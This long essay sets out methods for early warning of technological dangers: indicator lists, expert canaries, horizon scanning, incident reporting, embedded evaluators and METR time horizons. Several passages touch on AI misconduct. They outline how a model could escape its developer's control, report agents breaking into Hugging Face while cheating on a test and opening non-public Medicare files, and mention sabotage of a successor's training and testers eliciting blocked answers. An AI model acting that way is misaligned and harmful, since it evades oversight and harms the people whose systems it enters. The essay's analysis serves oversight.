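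A body can measure something close to the gap by hiring a team to attack a defended network and recording how often the team succeeds. The same team's results on an undefended practice machine would measure only c. In biotechnology, an inspector could order disguised fragments of a dangerous DNA sequence and count how many suppliers ship them.

Measuring the safeguards directly is better still, so a list of indicators must cover defences as well as threats. Useful ones include the share of DNA orders that suppliers check, the number of days most machines stay unpatched after somebody finds a software flaw, and the time needed to produce the first doses of a new vaccine. Some threat indicators are hard to interpret without them. For example, refused DNA orders rise when more people try to buy dangerous sequences, but also when suppliers check more carefully. Danger can also grow while the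 technology stands still, for instance if an inspectorate loses half its staff. In the alarm formula, this appears as a fall in D, the level at which harm begins.

### Working back from the feared event

Military intelligence has decades of experience in choosing indicators. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the Department of Defense for 30 years, describes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) how American agencies began listing the activities that might precede an attack. The lists grew out of the Cold War crises of the late 1940s, especially the Soviet blockade of Berlin. After North Korea's surprise attack on the South in June 1950, a committee drawn from several agencies met at least weekly to review the evidence, and it continued until 1975. Warning analysts call an activity on the list an "indicator" and evidence that it is happening an "indication".

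The procedure works backwards from the event:

1. Name the feared event, such as a Soviet attack on Western Europe.
2. Ask what any attacker must do first. It has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order.
3. Add what this particular attacker would probably do, judging by its military doctrine and its conduct in recent wars and crises. Actual conduct is the better guide. American agencies refined their lists after watching the Soviet Union prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.
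4. Break each item into things that somebody could see. "Mobilisation of manpower" may become a dozen separate entries.
5. Keep important items on the list even if nobody is likely to detect them, because a source may turn up by luck.
6. Tell the people who collect information exactly what to look for and where. File their reports by the date of the event, not the date the report arrived, so that analysts can see which events happened together.
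7. Judge what the indications mean as a whole. Ticking off items does not produce a warning by itself.

Even before a real attack, only a small share of the indicators on a long list appear, and the agencies detect only some of those. A mostly blank list is therefore weak evidence of safety. The agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate-range and short-range, but gave this up because the timing varied so much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations within a few days. The lead times in the table above need the same caution.

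Grabo distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attack is under way or nobody can call it back. Strategic warning also helps people notice what comes later, because they know where to look. She argues that the United States could have avoided Pearl Harbor if it had fully used its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet. In her view, poor analysis has often caused failures that people blamed on a lack of information.

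The same reasoning can produce a list for AI. Suppose the feared event is a model escaping its developer's control. The model, or somebody helping it, would have to reach the file containing the trained model, copy it to outside computers, obtain enough chips to run it and keep them running unnoticed. For each step, a monitoring body can test whether models can do it and check whether anything would stop them. The list can also start from a hoped-for event, such as a reliable defence. National Intelligence University (2024), which trains staff for the US intelligence services, includes opportunities as well as threats in its account of warning.

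Methods for anticipating war only partly apply to technology, because a new technology has no equivalent of military doctrine or previous wars to study. Intentions are also harder to infer. A large army at a border is among the best signs of an attack because a state rarely assembles one without expecting to use it, whereas a company that builds an enormous data centre probably only wants more customers.

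### Finding the milestones that others depend on

Experts can provide some information that history cannot. In *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published as an article in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a way to use experts to find early signs of large changes in AI. The title refers to the canaries that warned coal miners of bad air.

Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when some distant event will happen. The answers differ widely, and readers can't learn from them why the experts disagree or what to look for in the meantime. Projects that track current AI progress have a different fault, because they measure many things without working out which ones matter most.

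Their method also starts from a named event. The organisers first ask a varied group of experts which milestones lead to it, and keep each question within the expert's own field. For example, a machine-learning researcher would struggle to list the steps to human-level AI but knows the limits of the methods they use every day, and overcoming each of those limits counts as a milestone.

The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw graphs separately and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks, the only way to reach something important.

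In the chapter's language-model example, the feared event is cheap and effective manipulation of voters. The organisers would first ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. These people might answer that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. At a workshop, language-processing researchers, linguists who study how children learn to speak, and evolutionary biologists would then list the skills a more convincing bot needs and draw the arrows.

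Suppose their graph has five milestones. Recognising a person's mood has arrows to holding a long conversation, fitting an argument to the listener and imitating a local style of speech. Remembering earlier chats has an arrow only to holding a long conversation. Recognising mood has the most outgoing arrows, so it becomes the canary. Cremer and Whittlestone themselves suggest sentiment analysis, software that detects the feeling expressed in a text. Regulators could then follow research on sentiment analysis, or restrict access to it, before the bots improved.

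Sentiment analysis would have come too early to be much use as a warning. By 2019, models could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones more than 95% of the time. Fluent conversation came a few years later, largely because developers trained bigger general-purpose models on more text, which improved many skills at once. A graph of separate milestones gives little warning if the milestones all arrive together. Cremer and Whittlestone offered the example only as an illustration and had not held the workshop, so a real panel might have chosen a different canary.

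Their other example concerns AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, using interviews with 25 experts. They found three candidate canaries: representing the separate parts of an input in a form the system can recombine, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things the system cannot observe directly, such as intentions. Somebody would still have to devise a test for each and decide what score counts as success before it could be used as an indicator.

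Cremer and Whittlestone admit other limits. New research can add arrows to the graph, which may change which milestones are canaries. Progress after a canary may be too rapid to leave time to act, and the graph could help researchers reach the feared event sooner. They still prefer a structured guess to the private guesses researchers already make when choosing projects, and would rather follow too many canaries than too few. The graph has a clear advantage over a forecast of a date, because an outsider can dispute a particular arrow and see what follows if it is wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone also want the public to use the warnings, for instance in citizens' panels that discuss a coming application while it can still be changed.

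### Looking for what no list contains

Both procedures need somebody to name the danger first. Horizon scanning looks for dangers and opportunities that few people have noticed, by collecting suggestions widely and sifting them. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle and colleagues (2017) describe it as a search for weak signals of emerging issues. They started with 70 issues and kept 20.

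Kemp and colleagues repeated that exercise with a larger group. They asked each of 38 participants for two to five issues that were new, plausible and important. The issues had to be specific, such as a coming change in the rules for genetically modified crops rather than the crops in general. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues.

Participants scored every issue privately from 0 to 1,000, never giving the same score twice. The organisers adjusted the scores for each person's average and spread, so that people who used a wide range of scores did not have more influence. They kept the top 41 issues and assigned each one at least two "cynics", who researched it in depth.

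In October 2019, 25 of the participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed an issue stayed silent until at least three others had spoken. The participants then scored the issue again, still anonymously, and the 20 issues with the highest scores made the final list. The organisers did not seek agreement during the discussion, to protect individual judgement from group pressure.

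The discussion seems to have changed the ranking. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. Some of the change may instead have happened because 13 of the original scorers were absent, and the new ranking is not necessarily better.

Kemp and colleagues also appointed two secret "devil's advocates" to propose speculative issues, because most forecasting methods handle rare but serious events poorly. These two supplied four of the final 20 issues, when two people would supply about one on average. Their suggestions were hardly more novel than the rest, since 68% of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. Kemp and colleagues lower the 68% to 61% by leaving out two well-known suggestions, but the comparison is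 fair only if they also leave out everyone else's well-known suggestions. On average, 69% of participants already knew of the issues on the final list. This kind of scan may therefore be better at telling outsiders what specialists know than at finding things that nobody knows.

The earlier scan did better on subjects than on dates. It listed human genome editing as an issue for the next five years, and He Jiankui's announcement came about a year later. It also listed adaptable technologies for responding to pandemics, but as an issue that would matter most after more than ten years. Covid-19 arrived just over two years later, and developers built many of the vaccine candidates on such technologies.

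The best-known check on a scan comes from conservation. William Sutherland and other ecologists ran the first global conservation scan in 2009 and chose 15 little-known issues. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced what happened to those issues in scientific papers and the news. It found that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), the organisers' article in The Applied Ecologist, reports that almost all the issues grew in importance. Denitrifying bacteria, which turn nitrogen compounds back into gas, were an exception.

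Eleven issues out of 15 is encouraging, but the review has no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of 15 topics picked by a single well-read ecologist would have done as well. The organisers judged their own scan, and reviewing only the chosen issues does not show how many important ones the scan missed. News coverage is also a poor measure of harm. Showing that a scan made anybody act sooner is harder still, because several sources usually draw attention to an issue at about the same time. Even so, Kemp and colleagues report that conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing against invasive species about six years before the public took notice, which would give a slow regulator useful lead time.

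BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* describes the latest edition of the annual scan, which again covers 15 issues, including new AI tools and shifts in world food demand.

*Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* argues that most medical scans depend on expert opinion, lack objectivity and cannot keep up with the growing volume of research. Software can instead look for new fields in citation patterns. The results would depend less on which experts are chosen, but would cover only what researchers have already published. This method would probably miss a rich donor's new interest or a change in how the police use DNA databases, and Kemp and colleagues' panel found issues of both kinds.

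### Using lists and open scanning together

People who work from a list may overlook what is not on it. *Warning for the Gray Zone*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, deals with hostile acts short of war. Indicators work well when analysts know how an army prepares to fight, but these acts often call for different information. Analysts can also miss things when their work is divided by subject. In 1962, separate groups of American analysts followed Berlin and Latin America. Until shortly before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, they mostly failed to see that Soviet behaviour over Berlin might be connected with Cuba.

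Open scanning also misses things, because somebody has to decide what counts as relevant. The 2020 scan included a new kind of electronic probe that closely resembles a nerve cell and can fuse with living ones. All the research behind it had appeared in the previous three years, so no list from 2017 could have included it. The 2017 scan would have excluded it anyway, because its definition of bioengineering was too narrow.

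A monitoring body can reduce both problems by using lists and open scans together, with each supplying material for the other. For example, Kemp and colleagues' panel flagged cloud labs because these laboratories may not ask customers why they want an experiment done. A monitoring body could take the misuse of a cloud lab as its feared event and work back to what must happen first: a customer opens an account under a false name, perhaps splits the work among several laboratories, and orders the materials. These steps would give it a list of things to watch for and a list of checks the laboratories should make. Reports that match nothing on the lists would go to the next scan.

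Someone needs to be responsible for this exchange. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* reports that conservation organisations often ignored scans because the results had little to do with their existing priorities. It proposes that several organisations review the results together and that each state what would make it act on an issue.

Kemp and colleagues plan to repeat their scan every three years, which is not often enough for a technology that changes greatly within months. Staff monitoring such a technology need to collect and discuss odd reports all year round.

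## Getting information from those who hold it

Companies know far more about their own technology than anyone who monitors them. An AI developer has the test results, the logs and the unreleased models, and usually decides who else may see them. A monitoring body can ask for access, collect confidential reports from staff, rely on laws that require disclosure, station inspectors on site, listen to whistleblowers or take measurements from outside. These methods are listed roughly in order of how much goodwill they need from the company, starting with the most. Methods that need less goodwill produce information that is harder to suppress but usually less detailed. For example, seismometers can detect a nuclear test that a government wants to hide, but they can't show how the bomb works.

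### Access by invitation

Voluntary access is quick to arrange because it needs no new law. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

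Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that voluntary cooperation depends on good relationships, and that this may bias which companies supply the most information. A company with alarming results has the most reason to refuse, so reassuring results from voluntary tests are weak evidence about the companies that did not take part.

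In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, which has no legal power to demand one. In AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story, a British government spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The story doesn't quote an explanation from Anthropic, so readers can't tell whether the company refused outright, wanted more time or objected to the terms.

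Tests by invitation also tend to come late, shortly before a model's public release, when staff may already have used it for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. All three were still unreleased in early November, when METR described their use inside the company.

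Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, arise during this internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that tests on a finished model could not have caught this attack. Apollo wants to work as an evaluator inside the companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

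Companies also publish information voluntarily. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discussed an unreleased model, but covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Mowshowitz also reports that in November OpenAI published the perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of its base models over time and suggested that others use it to follow progress. Such a series is useful as long as the company keeps publishing it, but nobody can make the company continue if the numbers become awkward.

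### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

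The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, mostly with FAA money. A contractor provides the staff, many of whom have been pilots or air traffic controllers.

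Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file reports. On the paper form, the sender's name and contact details go on a separate strip. At least two analysts read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. They may phone the sender with questions. Then they date-stamp the strip and send it back as proof of filing, without keeping a copy of it. Before a report enters the public database, staff remove the names of people and airlines, give the month instead of the date, and replace the time of day with a six-hour block.

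People who file reports get two kinds of protection. First, FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the sender's name attached. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it waives the fine or suspension for a person who filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation still goes on the record.

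NASA has received more than two million reports, and recently about 100,000 a year. It states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens. Suppose reports of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude rise from 400 to 600 in a year. The mistake may have become 50% more common, or the share of pilots who report it may have risen from 20% to 30%. NASA warns users of the database about this. The penalty waiver also affects which events get reported. A pilot who has just broken a rule in view of radar has a strong reason to file, while a mechanic who notices standards slowly slipping has much less reason to. And once the strip has gone back to the sender, investigators can't ask them anything more. The system is good for finding out that a hazard exists, which would have been enough to save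 the TWA flight.

An AI version would have more trouble keeping reporters anonymous. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an account of a strange event in a very large training run may point to a single team. The operator of the reporting system might have to publish summaries that combine several events. The system would also need a regulator that can impose penalties and waive them for people who report, since the waiver is a large part of what pilots get in return for reporting.

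### Legal duties to report

Under a legal duty to report, a company can't choose whether to do so. Three sets of rules now impose reporting deadlines on developers of the most capable AI models.

| Rules | Status | Deadline for the first report | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
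| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

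The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model, or the theft of one, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The duty to report therefore excludes many near misses, although reports of near misses like United's are the most valuable in aviation. The EU code's definition is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches and models that copy themselves out of the developer's control.

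California's SB 53 covers even models the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't check whether they are useful.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that number. If it is accurate, the state could compare the 80 incidents with the incident reports OpenAI filed to estimate roughly how much the law's definition leaves out.

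Governments can also require companies to provide routine statistics. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics compel businesses to answer surveys. They suggest, for example, asking AI companies how much each industry uses their models, which could reveal that hospitals or power companies rely on a single model. They add that compelling answers works only if officials know enough to ask for the right data. It also works poorly for models that anyone can download, because no single company holds records of their use.

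### An 84-day delay

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI discovered what its agent had done at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the event, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the time after discovery. With a 72-hour limit, the government would have heard between day 47 and day 77. A 15-day limit would have changed nothing if OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August, because it then told the government within 15 days anyway. Under all three sets of rules in the table, reports go to the authorities of the jurisdiction that made the rules, and none of those is the Australian government.

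In the alarm formula, these 84 days are part of the response lag. A danger that doubles every 4 months grows by about 60% in that time, before any official starts considering it. If the government then needs 12 months to respond, the total lag is nearly 15 months, and the alarm level falls from 12.5% of D to under 8%.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident, so faster detection would have saved more time than faster reporting. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder, and may even reward it for not looking. Lawmakers could instead set the deadline from the date of the incident, with an allowance for incidents that were hard to detect, or require developers to review their agents' logs within a fixed number of days.

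### Inspectors inside the companies

Inspectors on site can look for problems themselves instead of waiting for a company to notice and report them. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors have permanent teams in the largest banks. Anthropic has compared its new arrangements with the banking practice, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

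What inspectors find depends on where they are allowed to go. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors knew well.

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits or evaluations.

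Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives METR much fuller access. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks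 and incidents, but it can require certain narrowly defined kinds of redaction. METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

A separate METR project suggests how much access can add. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team's 11-week study of the pace of research at Anthropic. The team reviewed performance data on unreleased models, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, though its access was limited. It could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public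 report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached from the public report alone.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November (terms quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, examining whether its models have tried to work against it and whether its monitoring would detect this. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Goodfire will study the inner workings of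 models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

Altman promised more than these terms allow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

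Another term allows Apollo to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of a true account that only a witness could give. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The limits on conversation are the most serious weakness, because assessors can't ask for a document unless they suspect it exists. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem with buildings. A real employee learns what to ask about by reading Slack or having lunch with an engineer from another team. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he too concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

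Both programmes remain voluntary. An AI company could let its agreement lapse after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The law Amodei has proposed would make embedded evaluators compulsory. According to Common Dreams, it would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal what a company has hidden from everyone else, including inspectors. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to federal regulators about its unreliable tests. Inspectors arrived that month and found failures that put patients in immediate danger. Her letter was valuable mainly because it showed people with the power to inspect where to look. But it came about two years after Theranos began testing patients. Whistleblowing depends on someone being willing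 to risk their career, so a monitoring body can't count on it for early warning.

Companies can make that risk larger or smaller. Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, or later broke it. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must also give them an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. An engineer from another department who comes across the same evidence has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of lawbreaking, so it may not help, because much dangerous work on AI is legal.

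Some of those who speak out have already left or lost their jobs. AJ Bell reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies racing towards self-improving AI of "gambling with our lives". His warning shows how worried an insider was, but as reported it included no specific event that an inspector could investigate. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, made a more specific claim. He had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and according to Boise State Public Radio, he said that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise about access. The published terms, which anyone can check, largely support his claim.

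### Detecting nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. An organisation in Vienna already runs the monitoring network, however. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine-tenths of them are working. The stations are of four types:

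- 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground. Fifty of them send data all the time, and the other 120 send it on request.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up the very low sounds that an explosion makes in the air.
- 80 radionuclide stations filter radioactive particles from the air. Half of the planned stations also look for xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test.

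The combination matters because seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but only radioactive material proves it was nuclear. Seismic waves arrive within minutes, whereas radioactive gas may take weeks to reach a station or never leave the ground.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's tests, from 2006 to 2017. The first had a yield equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT and came when the network was little more than half built. More than 20 seismic stations recorded it anyway, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, picked up radioactive xenon. The network found no radioactive gas after the 2009 test. After the February 2013 test, a station in Japan found traces, but only 55 days later.

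The designers aimed for the network to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. It now does better, and the organisation puts its limit at about 500 tonnes. A state could try to hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, making one kiloton look like 14 tonnes. Digging such a cavity in secret and keeping all the gas inside would be very difficult, but the network could still miss very small tests. In 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two weak seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too small for its data to establish the cause.

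Even this network needs some cooperation from the states it monitors, because its stations are on their territory. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for days. Stations in neighbouring countries can partly make up for the missing data, since seismic waves and gases cross borders.

### Measuring data centres from above

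AI training uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses both to estimate the size of the largest AI data centres. It finds sites through company announcements, news reports and building permits, and follows their construction in satellite images. The images show the cooling equipment, which is usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so cooling capacity gives a rough ceiling on the power a site can use. Epoch checks this estimate against permits for generators, turbines and power lines.

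Suppose an image shows 50 cooling units, each able to remove 3 megawatts of heat. If a fifth of them are spares, the building can use about 120 megawatts. A modern AI chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, might draw 2 kilowatts, so the building could hold 60,000 chips. If it contained an older type that drew 1.4 kilowatts, it could hold about 86,000, but each would be weaker. The image doesn't show which type is inside, so Epoch has to combine it with reports of what the company bought.

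This method reveals little besides capacity. Satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. When Epoch launched its database in November 2025, it estimated that the sites covered about 15% of the world's AI computing. Smaller sites are harder to find, and a developer can spread its training across several of them. A monitoring body could still use such estimates to check what companies declare. If a developer declared 50,000 chips but its cooling equipment could serve 200,000, an inspector could ask about the difference.

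### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that openness would give away their trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his fear that publishing exactly what is accelerating Anthropic's R&D would give others "a roadmap" and increase the risks that worry METR.

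The argument is strong for technical methods, because a training technique that made one company faster would probably work for its rivals too. It is much weaker for measurements of speed, because a company can't learn how to match a competitor's pace just by knowing what it is. Yet according to KSL, the redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the world, the share price or both. METR reduces this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

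A government can act on evidence without publishing it, so a company could give everything to an agency that keeps it secret. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial activity has conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. Outsiders also can't tell when such an agency has ignored a warning. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to see all the evidence and publish its conclusions, but keep technical details secret until rivals have caught up.

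The security objection is that each additional person with access gives thieves another way in. The evaluator METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Published accounts of incidents can also teach criminals new methods, so a monitoring body may have to withhold details of an attack until companies have fixed the weakness.

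Six evaluators working on Anthropic's own computers add little to the security risk that its many employees already pose. The risk would be greater if evaluators copied data from several developers to their own servers, where one break-in could expose all of it. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the security risk depends more on where it stores what it learns than on how much it is allowed to see.

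## Keeping the measurements valid

An indicator can become invalid while a monitoring body keeps interpreting it the same way. Results may reach the top of the scale, or they may come to depend mainly on a scoring choice. The test may contain errors, or its answers may leak. The company or AI system being monitored may also adapt to the test. METR's time horizon, probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, has run into most of these problems since 2025, and METR has published enough data for outsiders to study them.

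### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and calculates it in three steps.

1. Time the humans. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
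2. Run the model. It attempts each task six times, inside software that lets it use tools such as a command line. A program scores the results.
3. Fit a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time.

With t for the length of a task, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 1-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in this example would be 1 hour.

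METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 4 hours, not to how long a model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 4-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every 4-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

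### Running out of difficult tasks

To find h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that easy tasks put a lower bound on a model's ability and hard ones an upper bound, which is lost if there are too few hard tasks.

The curve shows how quickly this happens. If the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and b is 1, a model with a 64-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of them, and one with a 128-hour horizon on 89%. On ten such tasks, the second model would on average have about 0.9 more successes than the first. Luck alone often shifts the count by that much, so the suite could barely distinguish the two models even though one had twice the horizon of the other.

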